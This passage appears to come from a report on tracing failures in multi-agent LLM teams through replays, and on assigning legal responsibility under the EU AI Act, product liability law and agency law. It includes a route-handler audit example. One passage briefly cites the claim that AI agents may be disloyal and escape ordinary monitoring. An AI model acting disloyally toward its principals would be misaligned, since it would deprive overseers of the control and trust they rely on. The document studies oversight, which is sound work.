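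If the audit finds the fault in 18 of 20 replays with a corrected checker and in 2 of 20 with the unchanged one, correcting the checker raises the detection rate by 0.8, with a margin of error of about 0.19. If the audit had instead found the fault in 16 of the 20 replays with the unchanged checker, the original failure would have been mostly bad luck.

AgenTracer's labelling procedure tries each correction only once, so a lucky success can make it blame the wrong step. If the real error is at step 10, and a run restarted from any earlier step has a 10% chance of succeeding anyway, the procedure tries nine wrong steps first. The chance that it stops at one of them is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The true rate of lucky successes depends on how hard the tasks are, and Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

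A restored run can also diverge from the original even when the saved state appears identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies had identical hashes and the same random seed, but 9 of 24 diverged from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 of 24 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include how far the original run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Every copy matched the original after that position was added.

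Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed their departures from the original record, because the copies always agreed. An investigator has to compare an unchanged replay with the original record. The final scores were the same in every case, and nobody has measured how much such departures affect a team of real agents.

Replay has so far improved attribution only modestly. Chen and colleagues let their judge change the input of up to three suspected steps and observe the effects. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the judge correctly identified the step in about seven more of the 220 failures. They observed only three further steps because many tasks failed from "systemic design issues" that no single correction would overcome.

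Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset uses 15 agent frameworks and includes only errors that turned success into failure. The cause is then certain, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one text system the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error, so a judge could find the step without understanding the mistake.

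### Failures without a single decisive step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where a run is lost. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent and restarted it from many points in each, 331 times per run on average. If V(t) is the share of restarts after step t that succeed, then

loss at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t).

In one run, an ordinary file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to zero before anything in the log looked like an error.

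In 17 of the 47 runs, at least half of the loss came at one step. In the other 30, the agent's chances declined over several steps. For those runs, an overseer would do better to record several contributing steps and each one's share of the loss than to name a single decisive step.

Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same runs and gave 188 answers. Only seven named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent before and after 95 steps that the models had blamed, and at 64 of them its chance of success didn't fall. Two of the models also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Some of the misses reflect the limits of the measurement, because in simulations even the full set of restarts identified the exact step only 28% of the time. The 64 blamed steps with no measured loss are stronger evidence against the models'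 answers.

The study covers single agents and one type of task. It also shows a practical limit of replay. Shen and colleagues couldn't reconstruct about a quarter of the selected runs because those runs printed values that changed each time.

### When the cause is an agent that never existed

The formula for a decisive error covers only steps that took place, so it can attribute a failure only to agents that acted. Suppose the designer model writes a script that includes no reviewers, and a checker approves a faulty handler. The formula then attributes the failure to the checker. It can't attribute it to the missing reviewer, and it will attribute it to the designer model only if the log includes writing the script as a step.

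An overseer can fix this by recording the design as step 0, with the designer model or the human planner as its author. But correcting step 0 changes the whole team, so every later agent has to run again. The test then uses as many resources as a new audit, and its results vary more than those of a replay that keeps most of the stored work.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how often design is to blame. A language model labelled the paper's runs using MAST, its catalogue of 14 kinds of failure, and put 44.2% of failures under "system design issues". *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the other shares as 32.3% for poor coordination between agents and 23.5% for poor checking of results.

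The 44.2% consists of repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing context (2.8%) and ignoring an assigned role (1.5%). An agent that disregards a clear instruction may be running on a weak model. Cemri and colleagues chose categories where a better design could help, so the figure is closer to the share of failures a designer might have prevented than to the share a designer caused. A failure that occurs because the script has no reviewer might even be counted under checking instead.

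The classification is fairly reliable, since the model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the labels come from reading logs, and many of the runs used GPT-4o or older models in hand-designed teams. The share could be quite different for self-organizing teams. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the same categories to teams whose structure comes from training, so the categories can at least be used for both kinds of team.

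Changing a design and running it again gives stronger evidence than reading the log. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4%. A judge reading the log would have blamed the product officer, but changing the workflow was enough to improve the results.

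*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

### Testing design, instructions, agent and tool

Before looking for the cause of a failure, the overseer should confirm that the team failed, because the test or the expected answer may be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports that weaker models too often find the task at fault and produce plausible arguments defending the agent, so an engineer should check that finding.

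The record may also show a fault in the platform. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a classification that separates platform faults from agent or workflow faults. A substituted model, such as the one reviewer 16 ran on, is a platform fault.

The overseer can then test four suspects, changing one and keeping the others as they were.

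| Suspect | What to change in the replay | Sign that it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Add the missing role, check or connection | The team now catches the mistake |
| Instructions | Reword one agent's instructions | The same model now does the step correctly |
| Agent | Repeat the step with the same inputs, then with another model | Results vary, or the other model does better |
| Tool | Replace the tool's answer with the correct one | The same agent now does the step correctly |

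The overseer should test the design first because it is the cause that reading logs most often misses. But adding enough reviewers can prevent almost any failure, so the agent may still be at fault even if a design change prevents the failure. The overseer therefore needs a standard set before the run, such as "one result and one review for every handler". The design is at fault if it broke that standard. Otherwise it may still deserve improvement, but the search for a cause should continue.

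Tools, listed last in the table, deserve care because bad data can look normal. *AgentCheck* is a program that intercepts what tools return to an agent and alters it. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of ten tests when a tool failed outright, depending on the type of fault, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when a tool returned poor-quality data.

### The handler that was missing from the list

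Suppose the company ran Anthropic's sample script on its 40 handlers, and a customer later opened another customer's refunds. The handler in `refunds.ts` has no access check. The script returned 39 reports, none of which mentions that file. The team record shows that the first agent, which lists the files, returned 39 paths.

The listing is the decisive step under the formula, because a complete list would have led the checker to examine `refunds.ts` and, we assume, find the fault. This result is correct but not very useful, since it would be the same whether the agent was careless, followed a bad instruction or received an incomplete answer from its search tool.

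The engineers test the design first. They keep the 39 stored reports and add an ordinary program that compares the list with the files on disk. The program reports `refunds.ts` as missing, and a new checker finds the fault in 19 of 20 replays. The design is at fault whatever the other tests show, because the company's standard required a result for every handler and the script had no step to detect a missing one. This test takes little computation because only the added checker has to run.

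The engineers next check the instructions, which told the agent to list every `.ts` file under `src/routes/`. If `refunds.ts` is in `src/billing/`, the agent followed its instructions by leaving it out. The engineers can instead ask for every file that answers requests and check whether the same model includes `refunds.ts`.

If the file is in `src/routes/`, the engineers check what the search tool returned. Suppose the stored result contains all 40 paths, which means the agent dropped one. The engineers repeat the step 20 times with that same result, and the agent leaves out a file in three of the repeats. Another model omits no files in 20 repeats, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because a model that fails 13% of the time would still have a 6% chance of completing all 20 without an omission.

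The stored answer might instead contain only 39 paths, perhaps because the tool skips very large files. The engineers then replace it with the full list of 40. If the agent now lists all 40 files every time, the tool was at fault, and replacing the model would not have fixed the problem.

More than one of these tests can succeed, and the company should record every cause it finds. It should still fix the design first, because the comparison with the files on disk will also catch omissions caused by a different model, instruction or tool.

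The fixed team can fail in the same way if its planner assigns 20 handlers to one checker and 19 to the other. The engineers would run the same tests, but they could also look through earlier audits made with the same plan. If the planner left out a handler in four of the last 50 audits, they can estimate the failure rate before running any replays. They couldn't do this for a script that a model wrote that morning, because it has no earlier runs.

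## Assigning responsibility to people and organizations

In the audit that missed `refunds.ts`, the engineers found that the script had no step to compare the list of files with those on disk, and they can use this finding to repair the script. But a stranger has seen a customer's refunds, and only a person or an organization can answer for a failure, even if a model caused it. Somebody still has to apologize, consider compensation and make sure the script is repaired.

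### The candidates

Five parties could be held responsible for this failure. The model developer trained the model that left a path off the list. The maker of the agent software controls the runtime, its limits and its sample scripts. Anthropic fills both roles for Claude Code. The company that deployed the agents chose to give the job to a team and decided how much checking to pay for. The person who approved the design could have noticed the missing comparison, and the user who asked for the audit could have noticed that there were only 39 reports for 40 handlers.

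Several of them may share responsibility, for different reasons. Anthropic published a sample script without a comparison step, but the company ran it on a service that holds customers' data. Only the company knew that its standard required a result for every handler. It is therefore the natural one to answer to the customer, regardless of what it later recovers from its suppliers.

An agent called "reviewer" doesn't belong among the candidates for responsibility, even if it has its own box in a diagram that looks like a staff chart. It can't pay compensation or lose its job, and it doesn't remember the last audit. If someone asks why it confirmed a finding, the model will produce an explanation that may have little to do with what happened.

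The chart is still useful because the reviewer's box stays on it from one audit to the next, so the company can name a person as its owner. That person sees the reviewer's mistakes over several months, keeps its instructions up to date and can object if a colleague wants to remove it. In a self-organizing team, a role may exist for two minutes and never return, so nobody can own it in this way. The company has to assign owners to the things that last: the limits, the designer model's instructions, the sets of rights, the approval and the accepted result.

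### Duties under the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These are mainly systems used for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, or as safety components in certain products. A team that ranks job applicants would be high-risk, but one that looks for missing access checks normally would not be. The overseer of the second team can still use the duties as a checklist.

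None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. High-risk systems already in use by then stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

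The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a high-risk team for its own use has both sets of duties.

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify a risk or a major change to the system. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so providers of other high-risk systems must decide what to log. For a self-organizing team, the log should include the creation of each agent, because adding an agent with new tools may itself be a major change.

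*Article 14* requires providers to build systems that people can oversee during use. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight has to match the system's risk and autonomy, so a self-organizing team probably needs more oversight than a fixed team with the same job.

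*Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

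### Whether a new team is a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

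This test suits a fixed team. Removing the reviewer, for example, is a single change made on one date, and the provider can compare the new plan with the one it assessed. A self-organizing team may have a different architecture for every task, and the Act can be read in two ways in that case.

On a strict reading, each new team is a change to the system, and any team the provider didn't foresee may need its own assessment. Few organizations could use such a system, because an assessment would take far longer than most tasks. On a looser reading, the system consists of the designer model, the runtime and the limits, and writing new teams is its normal operation. The system then stays the same from task to task, but the initial assessment has to cover every team the designer model might write.

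The looser reading seems more workable, and it gives providers a reason to limit what the model may design. If the model could use only four approved roles and at most five agents, a provider could list all 125 combinations and test the riskiest. If the model could instead write its own code to define teams, the provider could assess only the limits and a sample of designs.

Article 43 also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Their changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. A designer model that learns nothing between tasks may not qualify, but the general definition of a substantial change also depends on what the provider foresaw. Under either rule, the provider's best protection is to describe the permitted range of teams before the first one runs.

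In his CERRE paper, Daniel Schnurr lists changes that could alter a system's risks, including new tools, revised instructions and "agent scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. He asks the EU's AI Office for guidance on which changes count as substantial. The paper's series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold. But Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small changes have added up to a substantial one, which would help guard against a threshold that is too high.

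One of his examples shows why assessing each part separately isn't enough. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses this estimate on the ward to decide how easily its alarm goes off. The vendor of the first system then updates it within a plan that the assessment covered. The estimates shift, and the ward system may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A designer model can create the same problem by combining agents that people have tested only one at a time.

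Redesigning a system can also change who is responsible for it. Under *Article 25*, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly stated that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The Digital Omnibus spelled out these duties and added fines for neglecting them.

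Schnurr gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chat system and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Responsibility is less clear when nobody decides on the new purpose. For example, an employee might ask a self-organizing team to clear a backlog of personnel emails, and the designer model might create an agent that ranks job applicants. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. An overseer can largely avoid the problem by listing forbidden purposes in advance and checking each new design against the list.

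Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services, except those that supply public open-source tools. If a designer model picks a new commercial service during a run, the provider will have no agreement with its supplier. An approved list of models and services solves this problem too.

### Liability for defective software

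Compensation depends largely on other laws. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Some summaries, such as Product Law Perspective (2026), give the date as "after December 9", but an official correction in May 2026 set the earlier date. Older products stay under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them later.

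The Directive explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is liable, and the maker of a defective component, which may include the developer of a language model, can also be liable. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold any of them liable for all of it, and no contract can remove that right.

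However, the Directive covers only death, injury, damage to property not exclusively for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. If a stranger reads a customer's refunds, no data is destroyed or corrupted, so the customer would normally have to rely on data protection law or a contract. The Directive could apply if an agent deleted the customer's family photos.

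For self-organizing teams, the most important question is when a defect arose. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect is due to software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes changes it authorizes others to make. A vendor that sells a model that designs new teams has arguably authorized those teams, so it would struggle to argue that a defect in one of them arose too late for it to be liable. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

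An organization takes on the manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. This liability doesn't cover defects in parts that the modification didn't affect. According to DataGuidance, the same principles apply to modifications from software updates and from an AI system's continuous learning.

A good record of the team can determine the outcome of such a case. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. Even if no record exists, the court may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption, but that will be hard if it doesn't know which agents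 existed.

The company should also keep its records longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months, because an injured person has three years to start proceedings. That period starts when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the liable party. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years. Designs, approvals and lists of agents contain little personal data, so the company can keep them for years and delete the more sensitive messages sooner.

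### The analogy with agency law

People have long delegated work to others who delegate it further, and the common law has rules for this. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt starts from the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Agency arises when two people, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Under the Restatement, an agent with authority to do so may appoint a subagent, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

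In the route-handler audit, the company would be the principal, the designer model the agent and the 40 checkers the subagents. If a checker missed a fault, the designer model would be responsible to the company for that mistake. The analogy fails here because a model is not a legal person. It can't consent to a duty, own money or appear in court, so the company couldn't claim compensation from it. A person or organization has to be responsible instead, and the rule about subagents doesn't determine which one.

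*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, describes a proposal to identify the principal by three signs: involvement in the task, power to supervise the agent and ability to control its actions directly. In the audit, these point to the company, which sets the task, grants the rights and can stop the run. The same proposal would amend agency law to recognize computer programs as agents, but a program with that status would still have nothing to pay with. The review also points out that such proposals rely on the common law and neglect other traditions, including the civil law of most EU countries.

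Agency law is more useful as a source of questions about AI agents than as law to apply to them directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against direct application and instead uses agency law to specify harms to avoid, such as agents exceeding their authority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses it to guide how developers train agents, without proposing legal personhood for them. An overseer can ask whether the model that designs the team has permission to create agents, whether it can give them rights it doesn't have, and whether outsiders might rely on something an agent promises.

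Kolt also points out that AI agents, like human ones, often know more than their principals, have discretion and may be disloyal. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work for software that operates at superhuman speed and scale. A manager can question a contractor about the people the contractor hired, but can't usefully interview 82 agents after a run.

Some proposals from 2026 address how organizations should delegate to agents. Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends that organizations limit risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and enable users to act responsibly. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with the task, with clear roles and boundaries. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology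 is working on the narrower problem of how to identify agents and control their access. Reliable identities would let a company trace an action to an agent and to whoever authorized it, but the company would still need a person who is accountable for that action.

### Who answers for what in the route-handler audit

The company can name one person for each of five decisions.

| Decision | Who answers for it | Fixed team | Self-organizing team |
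|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limits | Head of engineering | Caps steps and spending when adopting the plan | Also decides what the model may design and how many agents it may start |
| Approve the design | Security engineer | Reads each version of the plan once | Reads every new script, or answers for the program that approves it |
| Grant rights | Administrator of the code | Gives rights to each of the four roles | Defines the sets of rights from which the model may choose |
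| Watch the run | Engineer on duty | Expects the same five agents each time | Compares the agents, models and rights with the approved script |
| Accept the result | Owner of the web service | Confirms that there are 40 results and deals with any gaps | The same |

The engineer on duty must be able to stop the run without asking anyone. In a small company, one person may make several of these decisions, but whoever is in a hurry for the result shouldn't be the only person to approve the design. Each decision-maker also needs a deputy, or scheduled runs will continue during a holiday with nobody in charge.

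For `refunds.ts`, the security engineer would answer for approving a script without a comparison step. The owner of the web service would answer for accepting 39 results when there should have been 40. The engineer on duty did nothing wrong if the run matched the approved script, but would have had to act if a model had been substituted, as in the sample record. The company answers to the customer for all of them.

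The table omits the model developer and the maker of the agent software because the company can't give them tasks. But the company can use its contracts to ask for a list of known failure modes and for notice before a model changes. Somebody at the company must then receive that notice and repeat the ten-handler test.

### Approval in name only

The security engineer in this table is easy to blame. A company could name an approver, allow them one minute per script and hold them responsible when a script fails. Such an approver prevents few failures but shifts blame away from the managers who chose the tool and set the workload. This is more likely with self-organizing teams because each task can bring a new script to approve, while an approver can read a fixed plan carefully once and rely on that review for months.

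Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a deployer that assigns oversight to someone without the necessary competence, authority or support will itself be in breach of Article 26. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that, if the technology causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions. But Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review, so a company might try to satisfy it by giving the overseer a short course and a job title. Article 14 requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, and an approver who is aware of it may still have only one minute for a review.

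Another reply is that blaming the engineer who gave approval doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the Product Liability Directive. This removes one reason to scapegoat the engineer, but only for damage that the Directive covers, and the manufacturer could still dismiss them.

The most practical reply is to narrow what the approver is responsible for. The security engineer can judge whether every file gets a result, whether any agent can change files and whether each finding gets a review. A program can collect the evidence for all three. The engineer would be responsible for these points, but not for whether checker 23 understood a complicated piece of code. Whoever sets the engineer's workload would be responsible for how much time the engineer has.

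The company can also test whether approval means anything. Suppose that 5% of new scripts have a serious fault and that a careful approver notices 80% of those faults. The approver would then refuse 4% of scripts, or about eight in 200. The chance that they would refuse none is

0.96²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

An engineer who has approved 200 scripts in a row is probably not reading them properly, unless the scripts are much better than assumed. The company should first ask the engineer's manager how much time the engineer had to read the scripts and whether anyone pressed the engineer to approve them. If the company can't give the engineer enough time to read new scripts, it should freeze the script template and have the engineer read that properly once.
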